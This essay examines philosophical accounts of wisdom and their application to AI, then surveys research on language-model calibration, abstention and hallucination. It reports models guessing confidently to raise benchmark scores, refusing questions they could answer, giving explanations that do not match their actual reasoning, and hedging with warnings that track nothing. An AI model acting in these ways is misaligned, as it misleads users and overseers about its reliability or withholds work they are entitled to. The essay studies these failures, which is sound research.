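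The people rated wisest were both highly reflective and highly aware socially and emotionally. Those rated least wise were not reflective but had moderate social and emotional awareness, so this awareness without reflection did little to make someone seem wise. Participants also considered themselves less reflective than most of the examples of wisdom, but more aware of other people.

On this evidence, Glenda, the brilliant and cruel scientist, would probably get a middling score for wisdom. So might Mephistopheles, although he understands other people's feelings extremely well and just doesn't care about them. Ratings of broad types cannot settle his case, because reflective people in ordinary life are rarely evil. A direct experiment would describe an adviser who gives the same excellent advice in every version of a story, and vary only whether he is kind or cruel and whether he follows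 the advice himself. If people refused to call the cruel adviser wise but accepted the one who ignored his own advice, they would agree with Aristotle on wickedness and with Whitcomb on living well.

### Whether a test can measure an ideal

Swartwood would doubt that a test measured wisdom even if it perfectly predicted whom people would call wise. He compares wisdom with introversion, which a psychologist can describe without assuming that anyone ought to be introverted. But it would be very strange to say, "My mother is wise, but nobody should want to be like that." A correct account of wisdom has to describe a way of being that is worth aiming for, and data about what people are like can't show that on its own.

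The argument comes from Hume's point that statements about what is the case never imply, by themselves, what ought to be. Swartwood and Tiberius give the example of drunk driving. Research can show that it puts people at greater risk of injury, but the conclusion that nobody ought to do it also requires the premise that people ought not to put others at such risk. Similarly, a psychologist might show that people with high Berlin scores have calmer marriages. This would support the test only if a wise person should want a calm marriage, and some marriages are calm because one person gives way.

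In 2005, the psychologists Susan Bluck and Judith Glück called it "slightly bizarre" to suppose that a whole culture could have the wrong idea of wisdom, especially since culture rather than biology defines the concept. They added that ordinary people and experts largely agree on its central features. Swartwood and Tiberius quote them at length.

Swartwood and Tiberius reply that "not entirely wrong" is too low a standard. Ordinary beliefs about physics are not entirely wrong either, but physicists do not begin with a survey. Whole societies have agreed that slavery was acceptable and that women should be subordinate, and a person who shared those views would not have been wise just because her neighbours thought so. Agreement between experts and the public is not very reassuring, because the experts learned the word "wisdom" from the same public.

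They do accept that ordinary beliefs are a reasonable place to start. They propose collecting the main features people associate with wisdom, comparing them with research on decision-making and philosophical accounts of a good life, and revising each in light of the others until they fit together.

The objection concerns the choice of what to measure. It limits what psychologists can conclude but leaves much of their work unaffected. Once someone has chosen to measure humility, for example, the English debates are evidence against a particular questionnaire, regardless of why humility is valuable. Data can also count against the ideal itself. Some philosophers have argued from social psychology that human behaviour depends too much on circumstances for anyone to acquire the stable virtues Aristotle described, and the variation that Rudnev and colleagues found within each person might seem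 to support this view.

However, Aristotle never asked people to behave the same way everywhere. A woman who concedes more when she is wrong than when she is right is responding to her situation as she should. Conceding more to a boss than to a child with an equally good argument is much harder to defend.

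## What each account asks of an artificial agent

Psychologists who write tests of wisdom can assume that the people taking them have beliefs, including beliefs about themselves, and lives that can go well or badly, but nobody can assume this of an AI system. The best-known AI systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one word, or part of a word, at a time. An artificial agent is an AI system that can also act, for example by sending emails or spending money.

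Philosophers disagree about whether an artificial agent believes or knows anything. Followers of Ryle hold that a belief is largely a disposition to speak and act in certain ways, so an agent with the right dispositions has the belief. Others would say that it only imitates a believer. An evaluator can apply an account of wisdom without settling this, if she can record some behaviour in place of the state of mind. For her purposes, an agent "knows" an answer if it gives that answer reliably, however she words the question, and it "claims" to know the answer if it presents it as one to rely on.

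| Account | What the agent must have | What an evaluator can record instead | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility (owning version) | Beliefs about its limitations, and attitudes such as regret | Admitting gaps, seeking help, checking weak work | The regret |
| Accuracy | Knowledge, and beliefs about what it knows | Claims and disclaimers, compared with right answers | Very little |
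| Factual knowledge | Knowledge, perhaps with understanding | Right answers, including to new problems | Grounds it can reflect on, if knowledge needs them |
| Knowing how to live well | Knowledge of what is good for someone, where they stand and what would help | Advice on hard choices | Its own standing, if it has no well-being |
| Action (reliable good choice) | Knowledge and the power to act | Decisions, compared with what it identified as best | Very little |
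| Action (success condition) | A life that can go well | Nothing | The life |

Some versions of these accounts require too little. A stone meets the great-questions version of humility, and both a stone and a newborn baby meet the exact version of accuracy. An evaluator can exclude stones by requiring that an agent be able both to make claims and to withhold them.

Regret is harder to replace, but some of its effects are visible. A person who regrets being bad at arithmetic starts using a calculator. A system that gets a long sum wrong and uses a calculator for the next one behaves the same way. Someone who only needs the sum may not care whether the system is humble or just well designed.

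Behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine than in a person. A developer can add one line of instructions that makes a system end every answer with a warning that it may be wrong. Users learn something from the warning only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Whether an artificial agent can meet the knowledge account depends largely on what knowledge is. If a reliable process is enough, as reliabilists think, a system can know things in the way that the shoemaker knows sound leather by touch. If a knower must be able to reflect on her grounds, the evaluator would have to show that the system's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer, which is far more difficult. Right answers are not enough on either view, since an encyclopedia also contains them. The evaluator needs to test the system on new cases, like the loan that Leila's notebook did not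 cover.

The requirements also depend on one's moral theory. Groff and Symons (2023) note that existentialists would require a moral agent to have free will and express it authentically, while Platonists would require that the form of the Good can compel it. They use Aristotle's theory, partly because full moral virtue, as he understood it, is hard to reduce to a straightforward algorithm and so may show the limits of artificial wisdom. If they are right, the limit matters most to people who think wisdom requires being good, and should matter less to Whitcomb, who denies that wisdom is a virtue.

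### Whose life has to go well

"S knows how to live well" does not specify whose life S knows about. If S is a person, the natural reading is her own life and the lives of people around her. For an artificial agent, it could be the agent's own life, its user's, or the lives of everyone its actions affect.

If wisdom requires knowledge of the agent's own well-being, an agent that has no well-being has nothing of this kind to know. If some future system does have well-being, its good may be very unlike ours, and a system that knew only how to secure its own good would resemble Grimm's expert on snails. Grimm tentatively concludes that our concept of wisdom has an "anthropocentric slant". The slant may only reflect the fact that humans have been the ones using the word. Inhabitants of another planet who had never heard of human beings could presumably have sages of their own. But people deciding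 whether to trust an AI system with human affairs need it to know about human well-being, whatever the word "wisdom" requires.

Taking the user's life as the relevant one fits an adviser better, but it gives odd results when the user's interests conflict with someone else's. If a landlord asks how to get a family out of a flat by Christmas, a system that considers only the landlord's interests might give him excellent advice, but few people would call the system wise.

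Grimm suggests that knowing how to live well may include knowing what a community needs to flourish, which offers a way to include the family. He quotes the naturalist Jane Goodall, who praises indigenous peoples for judging a major decision by its effect on people seven generations ahead, but he does not decide whether she is right about how far a wise person's concern extends. If that concern extends to a group, the standing condition also changes, because giving the group effective advice requires knowing how near it is to flourishing. An agent with no life of its own could meet both conditions. Grimm's theory does not cover how to weigh the landlord against the family, so the evaluator still has to decide that.

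### Advice about lives the adviser does not lead

People often take advice from people whose lives differ from theirs. A celibate priest who has listened to married couples for forty years may know more about marriage than most husbands. But the priest has been lonely and jealous and has had to forgive people, while a language model has presumably had none of these experiences.

Grimm's view that people learn from experience how much things matter gives some support to both sides. A parent may expect a long car journey with three children to be bearable and learn otherwise from hours of squabbling. But Grimm also values old people, wise or not, as sources of evidence about what different possibilities are like. If people can pass on this kind of knowledge, a system that has learned from millions of their reports could have a great deal of it. However, the parent had probably heard other parents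 complain about such journeys and still expected this one to be bearable, so reports do not always teach what experience does.

Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?* that wisdom develops through a meaningful life and through what the sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls resonance, a two-way relationship with the world that changes both sides. They conclude that language models can be wise only to a very limited extent because they lack a body and this kind of experience.

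Their evidence includes an online survey in which 144 people read a definition of resonance and said when they had experienced it. They mentioned nature, personal growth, empathy, belonging and conversation. These answers help describe resonance, but the survey did not test whether people without it are less wise or give worse advice.

If a system's advice on marriage were as good as a priest's, Peschl and colleagues could still deny that the system was wise, but a couple in trouble would have little reason to avoid it. If its advice were worse in some cases, such as those involving grief, the system would also have a practical limit. An evaluator can look for such cases without first settling what wisdom is.

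An artificial adviser also has an ordinary problem with the standing condition. Suppose Smith, the complacent husband, asks a system how to make his good marriage even better, and the system has only his description of the marriage. A marriage counsellor would ask to see his wife. The system may be unable to talk to her, but it could ask Smith what she complains about and tell him that it has heard only his side.

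### Tsai's argument about final goals

In 2020 Tsai, who also defends the view that wisdom is a kind of skill, set out an argument that artificial wisdom is impossible in principle:

1. An agent is genuinely wise only if it can deliberate about the final goal of the domain it works in.
2. An intelligent agent cannot deliberate about the final goal of its domain.
3. So an intelligent agent cannot be genuinely wise.
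4. An artificial wisdom system is, at its core, intelligent.
5. So an artificial wisdom system cannot be genuinely wise.

The argument is based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, while wisdom also involves considering which ends are worth pursuing. For example, a navigation system can find the quickest route to the airport for a man leaving his family, but it cannot consider whether he should leave.

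Tsai rejects the conclusion and thinks artificial wisdom is possible. He disputes the claim that an intelligent agent cannot deliberate about final goals. As in his defence of the skill theory, he holds that experts deliberate about the ends of their skills. If an artificial agent can have expertise of this kind, the argument fails at its second step.

One way to deliberate about a goal is to make it more specific. Suppose a city tells an agent to keep the traffic flowing well. Before it can plan, the agent has to work out what that means, which is already a decision about the goal. It might mean a short average journey, but it might also mean that ambulances get through and children can cross the road.

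A critic could reply that the agent is only interpreting a goal that the city gave it, and that a wise agent could ask whether to pursue the goal at all. But people may be in a similar position, since hardly anyone chooses to want a good life, and people spend years working out what one would be. If that counts as deliberating about a final goal, an agent whose goal is to help people live well could do something similar. It would also need to reach a roughly correct view of well-being, which Tsai's reply doesn't guarantee.

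A more basic fault is the argument's use of the word "intelligent". Read literally, the third line rules out wisdom in intelligent people. The argument avoids this only if "intelligent" means "merely intelligent", able to find means to an end and nothing more. But then the fourth line means that an artificial system is merely intelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Tsai also discusses the legal scholar Joshua Davis's argument that AI cannot be wise because moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, which AI cannot have. Tsai replies that wisdom is primarily about well-being, so Davis needs to explain how wisdom depends on moral judgement. This reply is weaker if well-being means everyone's well-being, because weighing the landlord's well-being against the family's looks like a moral judgement.

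Even if an agent could deliberate about its final goals, its owners might not want it to act on its conclusions. The city would probably want its agent to notice and report that faster traffic is making a neighbourhood unlivable, but not to close roads on its own authority.

### Strategies for problems nobody can calculate

Tsai's argument is about what a wise agent can think about. Johnson and colleagues, who include Grossmann and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, start from the problems that wisdom helps to solve. In their 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning problems that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. They describe several sources of intractability:

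- Goals: the values at stake have no common scale, or the choice will change what the chooser wants, as having a child may do.
- Probabilities: nobody can list the possible outcomes, tiny differences at the start have huge effects, the situation keeps changing, or it is far outside anyone's experience.
- Computation: a best answer exists, but finding it would take more resources than anyone has.

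This is close to Grimm's explanation of why nobody seems wise about mathematics.

On this theory, people handle such problems at two levels. Object-level strategies produce possible answers. They include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal methods such as a doctor's risk score. These strategies often conflict, like the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". People use metacognitive strategies to find the information that object-level strategies need, choose between them when they conflict, and check whether the result makes sense.

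One example is Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money. Her rule of thumb is to put family relationships first, so she advises a compromise. To use the rule well, she has to find out what the quarrel is about and decide whether the rule or a strict division of the money fits the case. She also has to notice if the advice would have an absurd result. If one child were taking advantage of the other, she would question her usual advice.

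Johnson and colleagues think this second level is the weak point of current AI. They grant that language models have some metacognition and can, for example, sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them. But they report that models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudge the strength of their evidence. How well a given system does on such tasks has to be tested, and the results can change quickly.

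They also propose a different approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. Because people disagree about values, and today's values may be wrong, they suggest aligning systems with good reasoning strategies instead of one set of values. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction, in which a system holds back from actions that risk harm by any of several conflicting standards. To use this strategy sensibly, the system has to find out what those standards are and avoid overconfidence.

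AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly defines wisdom as higher-level rules of thumb that predict what will happen to an agent that uses particular lower-level ones. For example, a young manager may follow the rule of never missing a deadline, and an older colleague can tell her that people who follow it tend to lose their best staff. This version is perhaps easier to test, because the colleague has made a prediction.

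Neither definition requires the agent to have a life or well-being. An evaluator can look for each strategy in what a system writes and does, so these definitions are much easier to apply to AI than the success condition.

### How they would test it

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems with one another or with people. Johnson and colleagues think a benchmark for wisdom must describe each situation in rich detail, because wisdom depends on context, and must score the reasoning as well as the outcome. They find existing tests of metacognition too narrow because most measure calibration on well-defined questions, which are practical to test but very different from problems like a family quarrel. Reusing psychology experiments also has a drawback, because the originals are probably in the models' training data.

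Johnson and colleagues would start with the tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. As in the Berlin test, a system would reflect on a new and detailed dilemma, and human raters would score its response. Other models could replace the raters if their scores converged. The dilemmas should include some that an artificial agent might face, such as whether to carry out an arguably unethical request. Johnson and colleagues accept that no such test can replace experience with a system in the real world, so they want people to introduce these systems slowly.

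Scoring a system's reasoning makes sense because developers usually train a system by rewarding its outputs, so it may learn to make the same decisions as a wise person without learning to reason like one. As one remedy, the article suggests having the system state its strategy along with its answer and rewarding it only when both are right.

But a written reflection may not be what produced the decision. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models generate explanations that do not match their underlying reasoning. A benchmark of written reflections could then favour systems that write well about dilemmas. Using other models as scorers might make this worse, because models with similar training may give high scores to the same empty phrases. The dilemmas about an agent's own conduct are more promising, provided the evaluator also puts the agent in the situation and records what it does.

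### Objections to the proposal

*Tentatively against making AIs wise*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the goal of making AI systems wise. It treats wisdom as having good intuitions, which people can't easily check. AI systems might develop better intuitions than people about important new questions, but not so much better that people should trust them blindly. The post therefore favors systems that are extremely good at explicit reasoning and report that reasoning truthfully.

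Johnson and colleagues use the word differently. They think wise metacognition would probably make a system easier to understand, because a system needs some grasp of how it reached a decision to justify it. This answers the objection only if the system's explanations accurately describe how it reached its decisions, and Johnson and colleagues admit that current explanations often do not. Until that changes, users are better off with an argument they can check step by step than with a judgement they have to trust.

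A system could have all six of the metacognitive skills in the proposal, from humility to balancing viewpoints, and still pursue terrible ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the same is true of metacognition, the proposal allows for an artificial agent that considers every viewpoint before deliberately harming someone.

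Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful because people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good. This correlation may not carry over to machines. One explanation they offer is that serving the common good is often in people's own interest when they meet the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect. An agent that deals with each person only once, under no lasting name, would lack that incentive. They also note that shame and guilt help make human promises credible, and people cannot assume that an AI system has either.

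They reassure readers that, at least in the medium term, AI will remain a tool that supports human judgement and will not act autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with their opening claim that AI systems increasingly act as agents in the world. The more these systems act alone, the less an evaluator can rely on a person to catch a bad decision.

Even if people stay in charge, relying on a wise machine could make them less wise. Johnson and colleagues leave this question open. People seem to learn judgement partly by making decisions, so a manager who let a system settle every dispute in her office for ten years might be poorly prepared to notice when it settled one badly.

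### Three constructed agents

An invented example shows how much the choice of account matters. An evaluator puts 1,000 questions to three artificial agents:

- A knows 600 of the answers and claims to know none.
- B knows 100 and claims to know exactly those.
- C knows 900 and claims to know all 1,000.

She then gives each agent 100 decisions. A identifies the right course in 60 and takes it in 57 of those. B identifies it in 10 and takes it in all 10. C identifies it in 90 but takes it in only 45. Suppose, for simplicity, that no agent takes the right course without first identifying it.

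| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it disclaims knowledge | 100% | 90% | 0% | A, B, C |
| Questions on which its claim or disclaimer is correct | 40% | 100% | 90% | B, C, A |
| Questions it knows the answer to | 60% | 10% | 90% | C, A, B |
| Decisions in which it identifies and takes the right course | 57% | 10% | 45% | A, C, B |
| Right courses it takes, out of those it identifies | 95% | 100% | 50% | B, A, C |

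The first three rows are simple measures of humility, accuracy and knowledge, and the last two are measures of knowledge put into action. The agents rank in a different order in every row. Three agents can be ranked in six orders, and only C, B, A is missing from the table. An evaluator would get that order by ranking the agents on how much they claim to know, which is roughly what users do when they trust whichever system sounds most confident.

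C's 90% for accuracy is misleading. An agent that claims to know every answer is correct about its knowledge as often as it knows the answer, so C would score 90% even if it had no ability to tell what it knows. A's 40% is just the share of answers it does not know. On a harder set of questions, of which A knew only 50, it would be correct 95% of the time by saying it knew none of them. The evaluator can correct for this by averaging the share of known answers that an agent claims to know and the share of unknown answers that it says it does not know. B still scores 100%. A scores 0% and 100%, and C scores 100% and 0%, so both average 50%, the score an agent could expect from tossing a coin.

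The two measures of action disagree because a rate doesn't measure how much an agent knows. B always does what it has identified as right, but it rarely identifies anything. C knows more than A but less often acts well. Someone choosing an agent to act alone therefore has a reason to prefer A, while someone who wants answers she can check herself may prefer C.

Even A is not always the best choice of the three, because that also depends on what the agents do in the other decisions, which the table does not show. Suppose A and C take a wrong course in all of theirs, while B does nothing and asks a person to decide. If a right decision adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, A scores 57 − 43 = 14, B scores 10, and C scores 45 − 55 = −10. If a wrong decision subtracts two points, A falls to −29 and C to −65, while B stays at 10. But if B also took a wrong course whenever it did not know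 the right one, it would score −80 at one point per mistake, the worst of the three. So the evaluator also needs to record whether an agent holds back when it does not know what to do.

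## Testing whether AI systems know what they know

To apply the humility or accuracy account to an AI system, an evaluator has to compare what the system knows with what it claims to know. She can find out what it knows by making it answer every question, even if it has to guess, and marking the answers. Finding out what it claims to know is harder, because there are several ways to measure a system's confidence in an answer, and they can give different results.

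### Four measures of confidence

Suppose the evaluator asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given", a question that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes from a benchmark of expert knowledge. She could measure the system's confidence in its answer in four ways:

- Stated confidence: she asks how likely the answer is to be right and reads the percentage the system writes.
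- Token probabilities: a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). She shows the system its own answer, asks it to reply A if the answer is correct and B if it is not, and looks up the probability of A.
- Agreement: she asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers match.
- Internal probes: she trains a small separate program to predict, from the numbers inside the model as it works, whether the answer is right.

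Each measure can fail in a different way. Stated confidence is generated text, and a system may write "95%" because people often write that. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of small open models, found that stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%. Token probabilities can all be too high, even when they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Repeated answers may agree because the system makes the same mistake every time. A probe may work only on questions like those it was trained on.

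Training can also raise a system's confidence without adding to its knowledge. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Moon compared four families of models before and after this second stage. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed.

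The measures can also disagree because a system doesn't use all the information it has. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that these models' internal states reflect whether a problem can be solved, but that the models often answer unsolvable problems anyway. A user sees only the answer, which presents the problem as solved. A developer has more reason for hope, because the model already has information it could use to decline.

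Some AI systems do use their confidence to decide whether to answer a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o first had to answer every question in a multiple-choice test, and got 63.7% right. It was then allowed to decline questions. Its confidence in the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of which questions it would decline as other factors, such as the difficulty of the question.

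### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a system has a 10% chance of being right, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average and declining is worth nothing, so it should always guess.

Suppose a wrong answer loses L points. If the probability of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An evaluator who wants answering to raise the average score only when confidence is above t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

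| Confidence needed (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that AI systems hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, partly because many tests don't penalize wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit. If two systems know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on such benchmarks. Developers who choose between models by their scores will then tend to choose the guesser.

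Kalai and colleagues also identify a cause besides grading. They show that a model trained only to predict text will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the usual benchmarks would penalise it for doing so.

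"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes keeping the existing benchmarks but stating in each question the confidence required to answer and the penalty for a mistake. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% confidence as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The mathematical argument that guessing raises scores is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of any particular system's guessing is due to developers pursuing those scores.

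An evaluator who starts charging for wrong answers should look for three different failures.

| Failure | Who fails in this way | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False claims to know | Dan, who knows 60 answers and claims to know 100 | Count the wrong answers it gives without a warning |
| Needless refusals | Cleo, who knows 60 answers and claims to know none | Make it answer the questions it declined, and mark the answers |
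| Humble wording that tracks nothing | A system that ends every answer with the same warning | Compare how often it is right with and without a warning |

### False claims to know

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up article in *Nature*, gives a real example of two such systems. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declines many questions and makes far fewer mistakes, but its accuracy is slightly lower than o4-mini's.

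They then tested a simple way to reduce false answers in four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer.

This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. But its score, with a point subtracted for each wrong answer, rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a change that removed about two thirds of the wrong answers.

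Kalai and colleagues also told the models the scoring rules. All four models declined more questions as the required confidence rose, but still too few. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero without the double check and would have done better by declining every question.

SimpleQA questions have answers that the system may or may not know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether systems notice that a question has no definite answer. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a system should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted necessary information from standard problems.

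Researchers tested 20 models and scored each mainly by the share of unanswerable questions on which it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, did about as well with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as with 405 billion.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining from questions they couldn't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often made up information that was missing from the questions. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models' written reasoning expressed more doubt, yet they still gave definite final answers.

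Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train reasoning models on problems with a checkable right answer and reward them for finding it. That fits the argument about exams, since such training gives a model no reason to abstain. But the two reasoning models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be different. The researchers also used another language model to judge which replies counted as abstaining. It was right only 88% of the time on a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models mean little.

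A high score on these questions is also limited evidence that a system knows its own limits. Nobody could work out the dose for a dog without knowing its weight, so a system that asks for the weight has shown that it understands the question, but not that it can tell which facts it knows. An evaluator needs to test both abilities.

### Needless refusals

Instructing or training a system to admit ignorance can make it too cautious. Moon reports a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer whenever it was more than 10% confident. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, found that a carefully written instruction made models abstain more often on unanswerable questions without many more needless refusals. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), earlier research showed that models trained on human feedback tend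 both to decline questions they could answer and to give confident answers to unanswerable ones.

Moon's experiment shows why a high abstention rate can mislead an evaluator. Moon gave 12 versions of four small open models the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. When the rule required 75% confidence, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and they declined 91%.

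With the line offering a particular reply in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed how often the models declined by less than one percentage point. They were responding to that offer much more than to the stakes, though they could seem very careful to an evaluator who saw only the second figure.

Many of these refusals were needless. With the required confidence set at 50%, OLMo 3 refused 483 of 500 questions. When Moon made it answer them anyway, it got about 155 (32%) right. The models' token probabilities could have helped them choose which questions to answer. Moon adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers, then applied a rule from outside the models that gave an answer only if its adjusted probability was above 50%. On average, the models answered 46% of the questions under this rule and got 71% of those right.

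The outside rule's adjustment sometimes worked well on one set of questions but failed on another, and the rule then scored worse than the "I abstain" line. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also prefer a rule that decides after training whether a model should answer. They warn that retraining models to admit ignorance can make them too cautious, and they design their rule to give statistical guarantees about how often the system answers and how often it is right.

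Moon's models are much smaller than the four in the *Nature* article, which did decline to answer more often as the stakes rose. For large systems as well as small ones, an evaluator should probably vary the penalty for a mistake and check whether the system changes which questions it answers.

### Humble wording that tracks nothing

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to state its confidence more accurately. Two of the three trained versions learned to give 29% as their confidence in about 99% of their answers. On average this was closer to the truth than the original model's near certainty, so calibration and the Brier score both improved. But a user could no longer learn anything from the figure, since it was the same for right and wrong answers. These versions resemble the forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned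 to use 14 different figures, so the failure is not inevitable.

A system can also learn which questions are hard for everyone without learning which ones it can answer itself. A pupil might likewise skip every question the rest of the class finds difficult, including some she could answer. To test this, Moon trained one version of OLMo 3 to answer or decline according to how likely its own answers were to be right, and another according to how likely a different model's answers were to be right. The first version was no better than the second at choosing which questions to answer. Moon concludes that it had learned about difficulty in general rather than about itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the model's own results gave a small advantage.

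The caution that the first version of OLMo 3 had learned was also easy to undo. With a required confidence of 75%, it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. An ordinary user could easily write such an instruction without expecting it to make the system less cautious.

Expressions of doubt in a system's written reasoning may also be partly a habit. If a system doubts everything, its doubts don't help users find its mistakes. The developers of s1, one of the reasoning models in AbstentionBench, designed it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as well as in the final answer, more of the apparent abstentions were on questions the model should have answered, especially for models like s1.

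Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and adds a warning to 40 of its answers, but the warnings are unrelated to whether the answers are right. A cautious user who ignores every answer with a warning would lose about 28 correct answers, and the remaining answers would be no more accurate on average than the full set.

| | Right answers with a warning | Wrong answers with a warning | Share of the other 60 that are right |
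|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings track nothing | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Warnings track mistakes | 15 | 25 | 92% |

In the first case, the user loses 28 right answers, and the answers she keeps are no more reliable than before. She may be worse off than with no warnings, because she may wrongly assume that an answer without one is safe. In the second case, she loses 15 right answers but avoids 25 of the 30 mistakes. She cannot tell the two cases apart by reading a single answer, since the wording could be identical.

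Testing the system alone cannot show how much people trust a hedged answer. An investigator could show people the same answers with and without warnings and record which ones they rely on. The warnings help only if they reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones.

### Whether systems that know their limits also know more

Philosophers object to the accuracy account because a person could be perfectly accurate about her own knowledge while knowing almost nothing. This objection would matter little in practice if the systems that best recognised their limits also knew the most, because an evaluator could then use accuracy as a sign of knowledge.

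The most direct evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and told each model to answer only if it was confident. Models gained one point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and got none for declining. The researchers scaled the totals to run from −100 to 100.

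The table gives the results for four of the models. Some of the figures follow from the published ones by arithmetic.

| Model | Questions it got right | Wrong answers, as a share of the questions it did not get right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

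Claude 4.5 Haiku got less than half as many questions right as GPT-5, but on the questions it did not get right, it was far less likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining. It looks rather like Ben, who knows 10 answers and claims only those. However, the test can't distinguish Ben from Cleo, because it treats a question Haiku could have answered but declined the same as one it couldn't answer. A timid system and an accurate one can therefore get the same score.

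Jackson and colleagues found that some models did well on both knowledge and reliability compared with the others, some did badly on both, and some did well on only one. They did not find that ignorance makes systems more reliable, and a model's general ability did not reliably predict how often it would give false answers.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, ahead of the other 33. The philosophers' cautious person would do very well on this test, even though the score also rewards knowledge. A larger penalty for wrong answers would favour her even more.

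Newer systems seem to know more, but they don't necessarily recognise their ignorance any better. An undated article on the website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 got 57% right on the same benchmark and gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest. If those figures are correct and the two tests are comparable, wrong answers fell from about 49% of all questions for GPT-5 to about 37% for GPT-5.5, because the newer model answered more questions correctly. The article claims that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 false answers for every right one, but this compares percentages of different totals, and the correct figure is about 0.65.

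Other studies also suggest that models that know more are not always better at judging what they know. In AbstentionBench, more accurate models were better at declining unanswerable mathematics problems, but worse at declining questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* reports earlier findings that small models with special training sometimes abstained better than models ten times their size. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models whose recall of facts was deliberately suppressed so that they would depend on evidence in the text they are given. These models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones better than ordinary models' confidence did.

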